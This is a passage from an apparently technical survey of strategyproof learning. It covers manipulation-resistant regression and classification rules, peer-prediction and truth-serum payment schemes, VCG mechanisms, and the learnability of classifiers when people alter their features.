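Chen and colleagues also prove that under every strategyproof regression rule, if the other reports are fixed, the model's prediction for a person is the median of that person's report and two limits that don't depend on it. A report between the limits becomes the prediction. Otherwise the prediction is the nearer limit, and exaggerating further doesn't change it.

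Some evidence suggests that people respond to these incentives. Huang and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2015), in which participants misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof resistant line, the type of rule that sets median residuals to zero. Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2012), in *Algorithms for strategyproof classification*, write that people may try to bias an algorithm they don't fully understand, and that even clumsy lies contaminate the data.

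A strategyproof rule makes people report the prediction they want, which is not always the truth. Zara's managers, for example, wanted extra stock. If every manager wants a forecast 10 units above true demand, a rule based on absolute errors gives them no reason to ask for more than that, but the resulting forecast is still 10 units too high.

### How much accuracy honesty costs

Minimising absolute errors can produce a much larger squared error than least squares. In the retail example, changing a by one unit moves the kiosks' forecasts by 11 in total and the large store's by 10, so the kiosks' data determine a, which is 2. The large store's forecast is then 10 too low, which gives a squared error of 100. Least squares would have given a total of 9.9. Chen and colleagues could show only that the best ratio to the least-squares error that a strategyproof rule can guarantee lies between 2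 and n, the number of people.

Huang and colleagues closed this gap. Let X be the table of public features, with a row xᵢ for each person and a column for each of the model's d coefficients, including the intercept if there is one. The matrix

$$H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$$

turns the labels into the least-squares predictions. Its i-th diagonal entry, τᵢ, is person i's leverage, the amount by which their least-squares prediction moves when their own label rises by 1. The leverages add up to d. The new rule chooses the coefficients β that minimise

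$$\sum_i \sqrt{\tau_i}\,\lvert y_i - x_i^\top\beta\rvert,$$

with a fixed tie-break. The weights depend only on public features, so the theorem of Chen and colleagues makes the rule group strategyproof. In the retail example, the large store's leverage is 100/111 and each kiosk's is 1/111, so the large store's error gets ten times the weight of a kiosk's. The rule sets a to 3, and the squared errors add up to 11, only 11 per cent more than the minimum.

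Huang and colleagues prove that the squared error is never more than d + 1 times the minimum. Let r* be the list of least-squares residuals and r the list of residuals under the new rule. H keeps the part of any list that the model can produce as predictions and removes the rest. Changing the coefficients changes only the part of the residuals that H keeps, and least squares makes that part zero. The remaining part is therefore the same for every model and equals r*, and since the two parts are at right angles,

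$$\lVert r\rVert^2 = \lVert Hr\rVert^2 + \lVert r^*\rVert^2.$$

It remains to limit the size of Hr. Write W(v) for the weighted sum Σ√τᵢ|vᵢ|. If v has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, Hv has length √τᵢ. Adding up such pieces shows that ‖Hv‖ is at most W(v) for every v. The rule minimises W over all models, so W(r) is at most W(r*). Finally, because the leverages sum to d, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits W(r*) to √d‖r*‖. Together,

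$$\lVert Hr\rVert \le W(r) \le W(r^*) \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert r^*\rVert,$$

so the total squared error is at most (d + 1)‖r*‖². For a single shared figure, d is 1, all the leverages are equal, and the rule becomes the median, with a ratio of at most 2. The researchers proposed the weights themselves, and ChatGPT derived the d + 1 guarantee.

No strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below d + 1, even if the learner draws the rule at random from several strategyproof ones. Huang and colleagues prove that this limit holds even when the random draw makes honesty best only on average, provided that people care about their expected squared error.

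The proof uses d + 1 people whose features force the predictions to sum to zero, so the residuals must have the same sum as the labels. If that sum is t, least squares spreads the residuals evenly, for a total squared error of t²/(d + 1). Lowering one person's label by t lets the model fit the data exactly. Any rule with a finite ratio must then do so, which makes that person's loss zero. As the label rises again, the person's expected loss grows at twice their expected residual, because a small change in the report has no first-order effect on that loss when honesty is optimal. When the labels sum to s, so do the residuals, and everyone's losses together grow at a rate of 2s. Integrating from 0 to t gives a total loss of t², which is d + 1 times the minimum. This calculation adds the residuals as if they came from one dataset, although each person's path runs through different datasets.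 The resulting error vanishes when the proof averages over a large enough range of datasets.

A lottery does help if people care about their expected absolute error. To estimate a single figure, the learner uses the mean of the reports half the time and one randomly drawn person's report the other half. Suppose the third person in the opening example reports 11 instead of 5. Half the time, the learner uses the mean and her error falls by 2. One time in six, the learner draws her report and her error rises by 6. These effects cancel, so she has no reason to lie. The expected squared error is 21, or 1.5 times the minimum.

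With more coefficients, the learner draws a set of b people, fits their reports exactly, and uses the remaining freedom to minimise squared error over everyone. It draws each set with probability proportional to the determinant of that set's block of H, which favours sets of people with varied features. If person i exaggerates by δ, they lose δ when the learner draws them. Otherwise, they gain at most δ times their remaining influence. Their chance of being in the set is bτᵢ/d, and their expected influence outside it is (d − b)τᵢ/d. Honesty is therefore optimal if b averages at least d/2.

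The expected squared error is at most (d + 1)/(d − b + 1) times the minimum, so the learner wants b to be as small as honesty allows. It uses d/2 when d is even, and mixes the two nearest whole numbers equally when d is odd. This gives a ratio of

$$2 - \frac{1}{\lceil d/2\rceil + 1},$$

where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up. Huang and colleagues prove that no lottery can guarantee less for people who care about absolute error.

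| Coefficients | Best deterministic rule | Best lottery, absolute individual loss | Best lottery, squared individual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.75 | 6 |
| 20 | 21 | 1.91 | 21 |

The difference between the last two columns comes from people's attitudes to risk. If the third person in the example minimises her expected squared error, her best report is 6.5, which lowers her expected loss from 6.33 to 5.83. Exaggerating slightly substantially reduces her large squared error when the learner uses the mean, and adds only a small one when the learner draws her report. Huang and colleagues show that some lottery beats d + 1 for every positive power of the error except the square.

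Using a lottery safely therefore requires knowing how people weigh large errors against small ones. The leverage-weighted rule requires only that people prefer a closer prediction. The ratios also describe worst cases, so a rule with a better guarantee may do worse on particular data. For the values 0, 4 and 5, the median's squared error is 17, which is lower than the lottery's expected 21.

### One person, many labels

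The guarantees so far fail when one person supplies several labels and cares about all of them. Meir and colleagues give the example of a committee that decides whether teaching assistants should continue a strike. Each member reports how many assistants in their department are for and against. If 60 per cent of the economics assistants oppose the strike, their representative can serve that majority better by reporting that all of them do.

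The same thing happens when a learner must give every case the same label, positive or negative. Suppose one person has two positive cases and one negative, and another has two negatives. Most cases are negative, so a learner that follows the majority labels them all negative and gets two of the first person's three cases wrong. If she reports all three as positive, the learner labels every case positive and gets only one of hers wrong.

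Meir and colleagues keep people from gaining by lying about their labels. Their method replaces each person's labels with the single answer that suits that person best, then takes the majority across all cases. The result may have up to three times as many errors as necessary. People who prefer the winning answer hold at least half of all cases, and at least half of their own cases really have that label. The winning answer is therefore right in at least a quarter of all cases and wrong in at most three quarters. The other answer would be wrong in at least a quarter, so the winning answer makes at most three times as many errors.

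No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. Suppose two people have 201 cases each, all positive for one and all negative for the other, and the rule chooses positive. If only 101 of the first person's cases are really positive, she still prefers the positive answer and could get it by claiming that all of them are, so the rule must choose it when she is honest. It then makes 301 errors, whereas the negative answer would have made 101. With more cases, the ratio approaches 3. A lottery can reduce the ratio to 2 by choosing each answer with a probability proportional to the square of the number of cases held by people who prefer it. No strategyproof lottery does better.

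With more than two possible classifiers, the results are worse. Meir and colleagues study managers who train a shared spam filter on the same 1,000 emails but disagree about which are spam. Even when everyone labels the same cases, the ratio of any deterministic strategyproof rule grows at least in proportion to the number of people. Random dictatorship does much better, with a ratio of at most 3. A careful choice of probabilities lowers this to 3 − 2/n, the best possible for n people. Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2010) showed that without shared cases, no strategyproof rule has a constant ratio for linear separators, which divide cases by a straight boundary, or for conjunctions, which require several conditions to hold at once.

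Regression has similar limits. Dekel and colleagues fit a separate model to each person's labels, replace those labels with the model's predictions, and then fit one model to everyone's predictions. When the models are constants or lines through the origin, this method is group strategyproof and its absolute error is at most three times the minimum, which is again the best possible.

Even for a line with an intercept, the method lets people gain by misreporting their labels. Suppose one person has labels of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 4, and another has labels of 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2. The method picks the line x/4, which gives the second person an average error of 0.625. If he reports 1 for both of his labels, the method picks a flat line at 1, which lowers his average error to 0.5. His preferences depend on slope and intercept together, so the problem is closer to the arbitrary rankings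 of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Dekel and colleagues cite a result by Border and Jordan that, for a closely related range of preferences in two or more dimensions, every strategyproof rule that can reach every outcome is a dictatorship. They see this as strong evidence, though not proof, that no good rule exists for richer models.

The learner can sometimes do better if it has its own estimate of the answer, such as a retailer's rough forecast. Balkanski and Zhu (2024), in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, add copies of the estimate to the data before taking the median, so that the copies act as phantoms. The learner picks a number γ between 0 and 2, and the ratio is at most 1 + γ if the estimate is right and at most 1 + 4/γ if it is wrong. With γ = 0.5, the copies amount to 60 per cent of the number of real labels, and the bounds are 1.5 and 9. Balkanski and Zhu prove that this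 trade-off is the best possible for a single figure. For classification with three or more possible labelings, they find that an estimate helps little. If a lottery uses the estimate to get a ratio below 3 − 2/n when the estimate is right, its ratio can grow in proportion to n when the estimate is wrong.

People who supply only one label cause the same difficulty if they care about predictions for others. Chen and colleagues describe a rule for two people that gives each of them the other's label as a prediction. It is strategyproof, because nobody's report affects their own prediction. If the true labels are 10 and 20, honest reports give the first person a prediction of 20 and the second a prediction of 10. But if the first person cares even slightly about the second, she will report 20, which corrects his prediction without changing hers. If he likewise reports 10 to help her, both get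 correct predictions from false labels.

Absolute-loss fitting stops groups from colluding in this way only if their members care only about their own predictions. In the opening example, if the person whose value is 4 cares more about the third person's accuracy than his own, he can report 5 and move the median to 5. Annotators who rate a chatbot's answers may well care about other people's results too, because their ratings affect the answers everyone gets. A theorem in the section on human feedback shows that no strategyproof rule for k annotators can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare.

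## Paying for truthful answers when there is no answer key

The fitting rules in the last section had to keep people honest without paying them. A learner that can pay has more options, especially if it eventually finds out the truth. Suppose a bank pays an adviser to estimate the probability that a customer will repay a loan, and learns a year later whether he did. The adviser thinks the probability is 70 per cent. If the bank pays her $1 times the probability she gave to the actual outcome, she earns the most by saying 100 per cent. She would then earn 70 cents on average, compared with 58 cents for the honest answer.

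A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people expect to earn most by reporting what they believe. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, give the Brier rule as an example. If the adviser reports a probability of q, the rule pays 4q − 2q² − 1 if the customer repays and 1 − 2q² if he doesn't. If she believes that the probability is p, she expects to earn

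$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 - 2(p-q)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on her report, and it costs her nothing when q equals p. Reporting 70 per cent now earns 58 cents on average, 90 per cent earns 50 and 100 per cent earns 40. The bank can add a constant to all the payments, or multiply them all by the same positive number, without changing the best report.

Often the learner never sees the truth, or sees it only in a form it can't use. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives several examples. There may be no objective fact about a product's quality. Only a product's owners may know how often it breaks down. An admissions committee member who can veto a candidate can make her own negative verdict come true. In such cases, the learner can only compare people's reports with each other.

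### Checking one rater against another

The obvious method, paying two raters when they agree, pays them more if both always answer "yes" than if both answer honestly. Suppose the right answer to each question is equally likely to be yes or no, and each honest rater independently gets 80 per cent of questions right. Honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 per cent of the time. Raters who always answer "yes" agree every time, without needing to read the questions.

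Paying for agreement can also make someone lie when everyone else is honest. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or poor, and 85 per cent of people have a good experience with a good product and 45 per cent with a poor one. Someone who had a bad experience should still think there is a 54 per cent chance that the next person had a good one, so she is more likely to match that person if she says "good".

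Their solution, peer prediction, uses each report to forecast someone else's. The learner must first know how common good and poor products are and how often people like each kind, perhaps from past ratings. Each rater then says whether her experience was good or bad. The learner picks another person, the reference rater, and calculates the probability that this person will say "good", which is 71 per cent if the first rater said "good" and 54 per cent if she said "bad". The learner then scores this forecast against the reference rater's actual report, using a proper scoring rule. With the Brier rule, the first rater earns the following amounts.

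| | Reference rater says "good" | Reference rater says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater says "good"** | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| **Rater says "bad"** | 0.57 | 0.43 |

If the reference rater is honest, a rater who had a bad experience expects 0.50 for reporting "bad" and 0.44 for reporting "good". A rater who had a good experience expects 0.59 for reporting "good" and 0.53 for reporting "bad". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and raters don't need to do the calculations themselves.

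Everyone saying "good" regardless of their experience is also an equilibrium, and it pays each rater 0.83, while honest raters average only 0.56. Kong and colleagues find that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium of peer prediction. For questions with two answers, they show that a specially chosen scoring rule and a slight change to the method can generally make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, but the learner must still know the probabilities.

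Miller and colleagues suggest making raters fund each other's payments, so that they can't all gain by colluding. But honest raters then also earn nothing on average and still have to do the work, so saying "good" without trying the product remains attractive.

The method can also fail if a rater knows something that the learner doesn't. Under the Brier rule, she prefers whichever forecast is closer to her own belief, and the midpoint between the two forecasts is about 62 per cent. If she had a bad experience but knows that she is unusually picky, she may think there is a 65 per cent chance that the next person will say "good". She then expects a better score by saying "good" herself. Miller and colleagues recommend letting raters report such beliefs separately, preferably before they try the product.

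### Asking people to predict each other

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, replaces the learner's prior knowledge with a second question. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. Let x̄ⱼ be the share who actually give answer j, yⱼ the share that this person predicts, and ȳⱼ the geometric average of everyone's predictions. Someone who gives answer k scores

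$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j},$$

where α is a positive weight. The second term rewards accurate predictions. The first rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

This favours honesty because people treat their own experience as evidence about everyone else's. In the product example, people who had a bad experience predict that 46 per cent will say "bad", while the others predict 29 per cent. If the product is poor, 55 per cent say "bad", compared with an average prediction of 37 per cent, so the first term is 0.38 for "bad" and −0.30 for "good". If the product is good, the first term is −0.73 for "bad" and 0.22 for "good". Someone who had a bad experience thinks there is a 79 per cent chance that the product is poor, so she expects the first term to average 0.15 if she says "bad" and −0.19 if she says "good".

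The learner doesn't need to know any probabilities in advance, but the respondents must all start with the same ones. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, point out that the proof needs an extremely large number of respondents and shows only that the honest equilibrium pays at least as much as any other, so others may pay the same. A later version works for small groups, but according to Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, people can again earn the highest possible reward by all giving the same answer.

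### Comparing answers across tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh instead have each rater answer several similar yes-or-no questions. In the simplest version of their method, a rater earns 1 point if she and the reference rater give the same answer to a question they share. She loses 1 point if her answer to a question that only she answered matches the reference rater's answer to a question that only the reference rater answered. Answers to different questions match only by chance, so the deduction cancels out any agreement that doesn't depend on the question.

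With two equally likely answers and raters who are right 80 per cent of the time, honest raters agree on 68 per cent of shared questions and 50 per cent of the time across different questions. They earn 0.18 points per question on average. Raters who always say "yes" agree every time in both comparisons and earn 0, as do raters who toss coins. More generally, if a share π of the right answers are "yes" and raters are right with probability p, honest raters earn

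$$2(2p-1)^2\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

points per question. This falls to 0.065 if nine in ten answers are "yes". If reading a question carefully costs the rater 5 cents' worth of effort, a point must be worth at least 28 cents in the first case and 77 cents in the second.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than honesty if the tasks look alike in advance. A rater can answer honestly, give the opposite answer, always say "yes", always say "no", or mix these strategies. Always saying "yes" or always saying "no" earns nothing on average, whatever the other rater does, because an answer that ignores the question is as likely to match the other rater's answer to a different question as to the same one. An honest rater paired with one who gives opposite answers earns an average of −0.18. The highest possible average is therefore 0.18, which two raters get if both are honest or both give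 opposite answers. The raters must also not know who their reference raters are, or they could collude.

Always saying "yes" is still an equilibrium, even though it pays nothing. It stops being one if the reference rater is sometimes a trusted person who always answers honestly, such as a teaching assistant when students grade each other's work. The theorem holds however small the share of trusted raters is, but the payments may have to be very large. If 1 per cent of reference raters are trusted and they are right 80 per cent of the time, a rater who starts working while the other untrusted raters all say "yes" earns only 0.0018 points per question. A point must then be worth about $28 to cover her 5 cents of effort. At that rate, the learner pays each rater about $5 per question once everyone is honest.

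### What the payments cannot distinguish

The raters who give opposite answers are an example of a general limit. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if a learner doesn't know the prior probabilities, no payment scheme can always pay more for honest answers than for a consistent relabelling of them.

Suppose moderators label videos as harmful or harmless. In one country 30 per cent of videos are harmful and in another 70 per cent are, but the two situations are otherwise mirror images. If moderators in the first country are honest and those in the second swap the labels, the learner receives the same pattern of reports from both and pays both the same. Likewise, swapping in the first country pays the same as honesty in the second. Honesty therefore cannot pay more than swapping in both countries, because if it pays more in the first, it pays less in the second.

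A learner who knows that most videos are harmless could detect the swap. Kong and Schoenebeck also consider relabelling unlikely because it takes much coordination. They designed a mechanism in which honesty pays as much as any relabelling and more than any other equilibrium where everyone uses the same strategy.

Irrelevant cues are a more realistic danger because raters can all follow the same one without talking to each other. Suppose raters judge whether a chatbot's answers are correct. Half of the answers are long, and length is unrelated to correctness. If everyone approves the long answers and rejects the short ones, they agree on every shared question and on half of the pairs of different questions. They earn 0.50 points per question under the method of Dasgupta and Ghosh for almost no work, compared with 0.18 for honest judgements. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes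 that raters' observations are related only through the right answer.

A few trusted raters won't solve the problem either. Someone who switches to honest work gains 0.18 when the learner compares her with a trusted rater, but loses 0.50 when it compares her with anyone else. Even if the work took no effort, switching would raise her average payment only if trusted raters made up more than 74 per cent of reference raters. The learner can't fix this by changing the payment formula, because reports based on length look the same as those of raters who never make a mistake.

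Miller and colleagues discuss a similar case, Canice Prendergast's model of "yes men", in which an employee has her own opinion and some idea of what her boss will think. No scoring rule based on the boss's report can fully separate the two. Miller and colleagues recommend asking separately about everything that might help predict the other person's report. A restaurant reviewer, for example, could rate the food, decor and service.

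### When people care about the decision

So far, the raters have cared only about their payments and the effort of earning them. If they also care about what the learner does, the learner can try to pay them enough to outweigh that interest. In the product example, someone who had a bad experience expects about 0.06 points more from honesty than from saying "good". If she is a friend of the manufacturer and would give up $5 for a good review, each point must be worth more than $81. Miller and colleagues show that scaling up payments in this way works for any outside interest up to a limit that the learner chooses, though it may also make raters work harder than the learner needs. The scaling also applies to payments in the dishonest equilibrium, where everyone who says "good" now earns $67.

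People may also care about what the result reveals about them. Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2018), in *Buying Private Data without Verification*, give the example of a survey on how common AIDS is among university professors. If there is no limit to how much people may value their privacy, no finite payment will persuade everyone to take part honestly. Their version of peer prediction adds random noise to the published result and the payments, so one person's answer has little effect on what others can find out. In equilibrium, enough people then answer honestly to give an accurate estimate.

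Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, developed between 1961 and 1973, address people's interest in the decision by charging each person for the harm their report does to everyone else. For example, three clinics share a screening model whose threshold can be strict or lenient. The first clinic would pay up to $60 a month for the strict threshold, while the second and third would pay up to $40 and $10 for the lenient one. The learner chooses the strict threshold because $60 is more than the other two clinics' combined $50, and charges the first clinic the $50 that they lose. The other two pay nothing because their reports don't change the decision.

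The first clinic can't lower its bill by reporting a different value, unless it gives up the strict threshold. The second clinic could get the lenient one by claiming that it was worth $55, but would then have to pay $50 for something worth $40 to it. To see why honesty is always best, let vᵢ(x) be person i's true value for decision x and v̂ⱼ(x) the value that person j reports. After the payment, person i is left with

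$$v_i(x) + \sum_{j\neq i}\hat{v}_j(x) - C_i,$$

where Cᵢ is the highest total value that the others could have had without her. She can't affect Cᵢ, and the learner chooses x to maximise the total reported value. If she reports her true values, it therefore chooses the decision that is best for her after payment. VCG is thus strategyproof, while peer prediction makes honesty best only if others are honest too. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that people may rank the outcomes in any order, and here everyone prefers to pay less.

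The $50 has to leave the group, because paying it to the second and third clinics would give them a reason to exaggerate their losses. VCG is also vulnerable to collusion. If those two clinics each claim that the lenient threshold is worth $100, they get that threshold and neither pays anything, because either claim alone would have been enough.

People may not be able to put a number on their preferences. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) asks them to compare pairs of options instead. In its main example, the planner of an electricity grid needs households to adjust their heating or cooling with as little total discomfort as possible. The planner asks each household K questions, chosen to be as informative as possible, and estimates its costs from the answers. The planner then picks the plan with the lowest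 estimated total cost and pays each household the amount by which its contribution reduces the others' estimated costs.

Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a household can gain at most a small amount ε by answering falsely, whatever the others do. An honest household also loses at most ε by taking part. If each household's costs depend on d unknown numbers, ε is roughly proportional to d/√K, where K is the number of questions, so asking four times as many questions roughly halves it. When the process repeats over T rounds, the total gain from lying grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the average gain per round goes to zero as T grows.

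In a simulation, each household answered 1,000 questions, and one household misreported its preferences. When the planner paid households their estimated costs, that household raised its payoff by up to 0.22 by overstating its costs. With VCG payments, none of the four misreports tested raised its payoff by more than 0.03.

These guarantees assume that costs are a weighted sum of known features and don't change, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring an option follows a fixed curve. The planner may also need a lot of money. In the repeated version, it pays each household twice the highest possible cost for every comparison, and Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that VCG may not balance the budget. The theorems cover only one household lying alone, so they give no protection against pairs like the two clinics. The section on human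 feedback covers people who use their ratings to steer a model.

### Whether people respond as the theory predicts

The evidence is fairly encouraging when the truth later becomes known. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment by Nelson and Bessler (1989) in which people who received training and feedback learned that honesty was best under a proper scoring rule. Jensen and Peterson (1973) found that people reported essentially the same probabilities under three rules, but had trouble understanding rules that mixed gains and losses. People who dislike risk may also distort their reports. The learner can correct for this by paying in lottery tickets, so that a higher score gives a better chance of a fixed prize. Experiments suggest that this helps, especially if people understand the procedure well.

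Peer prediction did worse in a test that Gao and colleagues ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. According to Kong and colleagues, participants who were paid a flat fee told the truth more often than those who received peer-prediction payments. The test may have been unfavourable to the method. Participants only had to report a signal they had received, which took little effort, so a flat fee gave them no reason to lie or cut corners. The researchers also told them the payoffs without explaining that honesty was an equilibrium, whereas someone running a real survey would probably explain this.

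That explanation may be hard to give. Lehmann (2024) reviews methods for eliciting information without verification and finds that most are too complex to explain to participants and that researchers need to test them more. Simple, intuitive methods may be easier to test and use.

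## Features that people change to be classified favourably

In the section on labels, people could misreport their labels but their features were public. Loan applicants are in the opposite position. They can't easily fake whether they will repay, but they can open or close credit cards to raise the score on which a bank bases its decision. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model such cases as a game. The learner first publishes a classifier, and people then alter their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. The learner wants its decisions to be right for people's original features. (Users of recommendation platforms also adapt their behaviour to an algorithm, but a later section covers them.)

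Suppose that people with a credit score of at least 620 will repay a loan and others won't, and that anyone can raise their score by up to 30 points without becoming a safer borrower. If the bank requires a score of 620, everyone with an original score of 590 or more can get a loan. If it requires 650, exactly the people who will repay can get one, although those who start below 650 have to raise their scores first.

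In general, let N_x be the set of features that someone with original features x is able and willing to move to, including x itself. Write h(x) = 1 if the classifier h accepts features x. Publishing h then has the same effect as applying an induced rule, h′, to the original features:

$$h'(x) = 1 \iff h(x') = 1 \text{ for some } x' \in N_x.$$

In the example, h is the bar at 650 and h′ is a bar at 620. The learner must publish a rule whose induced rule is accurate.

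Raising the cutoff works because every applicant can raise their score by the same amount. If half of them can add 30 points and the rest can't add any, no single cutoff classifies both groups correctly. A cutoff of 650 rejects safe borrowers who can't raise their scores, and a cutoff of 620 accepts risky borrowers who can.

Finding the best rule may also take too long. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, nearly optimal learning algorithm for separable costs, where moving from x to y costs max(0, g(y) − f(x)) for some functions f and g. People then all aim for the accepted point with the lowest g(y), so every induced rule is a threshold on f(x). For general costs, the same paper proves that finding the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to local optima, which are rules that no small change would improve. No algorithm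 can always find one in polynomial time unless P = PLS, which would mean that a large class of local search problems can all be solved quickly, something nobody knows how to do.

### How moving can make a simple class unlearnable

Even with unlimited computing time, a learner needs enough data. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard framework for measuring how much. A class of rules is PAC learnable if, for any ε and δ above zero, some fixed number of independent examples lets an algorithm find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error is within ε of the best in the class. This number must be the same for every population the examples might come from.

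Whether this is possible depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of marking each point "accept" or "reject", it contains a rule that gives those answers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Bars on a credit score have VC dimension 1, because no bar accepts a score of 600 and rejects one of 700. A class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If a class shatters 2,000 points and the learner has seen the right answers for 1,000 of them, every combination of answers for the other 1,000 is still possible, so the learner can only guess.

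In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) prove that a class can be learnable while its induced class is not, even when everyone can move only a fixed distance. They construct a class of rules for a single feature that has VC dimension 1, but whose induced class has infinite VC dimension whatever the distance. The learner has honest data in this setting, since its training examples show people's original features.

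A small version of the construction has four rules. One accepts only the value 1.1, one only 2.01, one only 1.11 and 2.11, and one accepts nothing. No two rules accept the same value. Shattering two points would require one rule that accepts both and another that accepts only the first, so the class can't shatter any pair and its VC dimension is 1.

Now suppose everyone can change their value by up to 1/3. A person who starts at 4/3 can reach any value from 1 to 5/3, and a person who starts at 7/3 can reach any value from 2 to 8/3.

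| Values the rule accepts | Person at 4/3 | Person at 7/3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | rejected | rejected |
| 1.1 | moves to 1.1, accepted | rejected |
| 2.01 | rejected | moves to 2.01, accepted |
| 1.11 and 2.11 | moves to 1.11, accepted | moves to 2.11, accepted |

All four combinations occur, so the induced class shatters the pair and has VC dimension 2.

The decimals identify the rule, so if nobody moves, a learner who finds out that 1.11 is acceptable knows which rule is right and that 2.11 is acceptable too. When people can move, the right answer for the person at 4/3 shows only that the rule accepts something near 1, so the learner still doesn't know the right answer for the person at 7/3.

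The same trick works with any number of people. For n people, each subset S of the numbers 1 to n has a rule that accepts i + x_S for each i in S, where x_S has a 1 in the j-th decimal place for every j in S. The original class still has VC dimension 1, but the induced class has VC dimension n. To get a single class that fails for every distance, Filmus and colleagues place infinitely many such families side by side along the line, covering every n and every scale of movement. Earlier examples, such as one by Zhang and Conitzer, relied on people having different kinds of moves available, whereas here everyone has the same simple kind of move.

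### Which classifiers remain learnable

No bank would use a rule that accepts only 1.11 and 2.11. Filmus and colleagues also prove that a class of rules remains learnable if one formula can describe the class and another can describe where each person can move. The formulas may use arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials, logarithms, and logical terms such as "and", "not", "for some" and "for every".

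The proof starts from the condition that defines h′, "some x′ in N_x has h(x′) = 1", which is itself a formula of this kind with the same adjustable parameters as h. Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that any set of real numbers described by such a formula consists of finitely many points and intervals. This rules out the unlearnable class above, whose rules between them accept infinitely many isolated values. A later theorem by Johnson and Laskowski then shows that a class with k parameters can label m people in at most C·m^k different ways, where C doesn't depend on m. Shattering m people requires 2^m labelings, which is more than C·m^k once m is large enough. For example, if k is 3 and C is 1, the class can't shatter ten people, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024 and 10³ is 1,000.

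The theorem covers most classifiers in common use:

- linear classifiers, and those based on polynomials of limited degree
- decision trees of limited depth
- neural networks of a fixed size with standard activation functions, such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh.

The theorem covers moves limited by ordinary distance or by any of several measures of the difference between probability distributions, and it allows some people to move further than others. It doesn't cover movement that follows an endlessly repeating pattern, and Filmus and colleagues show that such patterns can make the problem unlearnable again.

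The theorem guarantees that some finite number of examples is enough, but that number may be very large. Wilkie's proof gives no way to calculate C. When the formulas use only polynomials, Filmus and colleagues get an explicit bound on the VC dimension, proportional to k² times the number of features. For a neural network, k is the number of weights, so if the network is large, the bound is too large to be of much practical use. The theorem also doesn't make the best rule any easier to compute.

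### When the learner sees only altered features

A bank that updates its rule as applicants arrive may never see their original features. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* studies this online problem. In each round, the learner publishes a classifier and one person responds, changing their features only if that gets them accepted. The learner then sees the features after any change and finds out the correct decision. It knows which changes are possible and has n candidate rules, or hypotheses. Suppose for now that one of them would make no mistakes if the learner published it in every round.

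If people couldn't change their features, the learner could follow the majority of the hypotheses that had been right so far. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of them, so with 1,000 hypotheses it would make at most nine mistakes.

Strategic people can make the number of mistakes grow in proportion to n. Suppose there are 1,000 credentials, and hypothesis i accepts only people with credential i. Unqualified people come in 1,000 types, and type i can get any credential except number i. Every applicant is type 437, but the learner doesn't know this. Hypothesis 437 would correctly reject them all. If the learner publishes hypothesis 12 instead, the applicant gets credential 12 and the learner wrongly accepts them. An unqualified person with credential 12 could be any type except 12, so the mistake eliminates only hypothesis 12. If the hidden type is random, a learner who tries the hypotheses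 one by one makes about 500 mistakes on average.

A learner could avoid these mistakes by rejecting everyone. The full construction therefore includes a few other types, such as a qualified person who can get any credential, so that learners who try this or other strategies still make mistakes. Over T rounds, every learner can face a sequence of people on which it makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to the smaller of n and √T. This is the first such bound that also applies to learners who choose their classifiers at random. Learners do even worse if they don't know which moves are possible. The paper cites a 2023 proof by Shao and colleagues that the number of mistakes must then grow in proportion to n.

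Randomising can help in the short run. With a small probability p, the learner accepts everyone. Nobody then has a reason to move, so it sees the person's original features and can eliminate every hypothesis that would have been wrong about them. Otherwise, it publishes a random hypothesis from those that remain. If a share s of the remaining hypotheses would be wrong about the next person, a random one is wrong with probability s, while accepting everyone would eliminate that whole share. The learner therefore can't keep making mistakes without also making progress, and its expected number of mistakes is at most

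$$pT + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\ln n.$$

With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, the best p is about 2.6 per cent, and the bound is about 519 mistakes. Trying the hypotheses one at a time could lead to 999 mistakes. Over a million rounds, the bound rises to more than 5,000, so trying them one at a time is better.

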